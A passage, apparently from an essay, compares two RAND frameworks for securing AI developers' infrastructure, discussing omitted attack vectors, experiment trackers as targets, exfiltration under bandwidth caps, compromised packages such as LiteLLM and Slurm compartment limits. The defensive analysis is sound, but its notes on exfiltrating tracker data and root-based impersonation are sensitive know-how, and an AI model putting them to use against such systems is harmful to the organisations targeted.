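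The two lists also match less closely than one would expect from the number 38. The new list has no vector for deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain. It also has none for alternative ways of logging in, where RAND had put ShadowRay and the open Kubernetes consoles. It keeps the vector for the machine-learning stack but covers it in one short paragraph without examples, so ShellTorch, MLflow and LeftoverLocals no longer appear there.

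Coverage of researchers' everyday tools is better. Under additional copies of sensitive data, RAND now mentions notebooks on personal devices, chat logs, leftover checkpoints and abandoned code. It also describes build systems and artifact repositories as particularly sensitive targets. But its detailed list of vectors doesn't name experiment trackers, which may be the best single place to steal research insights. A tracker keeps a team's failed runs as well as its successes, and RAND counts knowing what does not work as an insight.

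Those records are also tiny compared with weights. One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server limited to sending out 400 KB an hour. A megabyte of training settings could be sent out under that cap in two and a half hours, so a cap that protects the weights does almost nothing for the tracker. The tracker needs a login and permissions that keep one team from reading another's runs.

The experts RAND consulted in 2025 considered exposed credentials, misconfiguration and compromised software packages feasible even for amateurs. RAND's earlier study put amateurs' chance of succeeding through third-party code in a company's software at 20% or less. The later study used a different scoring method and asked about a different target, so the difference doesn't measure a trend. Still, the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM's users fit the later judgment better.

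Several of the new protections suit clusters well. At ISL1, companies keep internal test models, debugging sandboxes and test interfaces off the public internet or, if that is impossible, behind a strong login. This rule alone would have blocked both ShadowRay campaigns if it had been applied to Ray's dashboard. At ISL3, companies also fix the versions of outside software they use, so a build doesn't automatically pick up a new malicious release, such as the altered versions of LiteLLM.

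At ISL4, the operating system or the virtual-machine layer must stop even an administrator in one compartment from reading files in another. An ordinary Slurm cluster can't do that, because anyone with root on one node can copy the key and use it to impersonate any user. A company that wants this protection would probably have to give each compartment its own cluster, with a separate key and storage.
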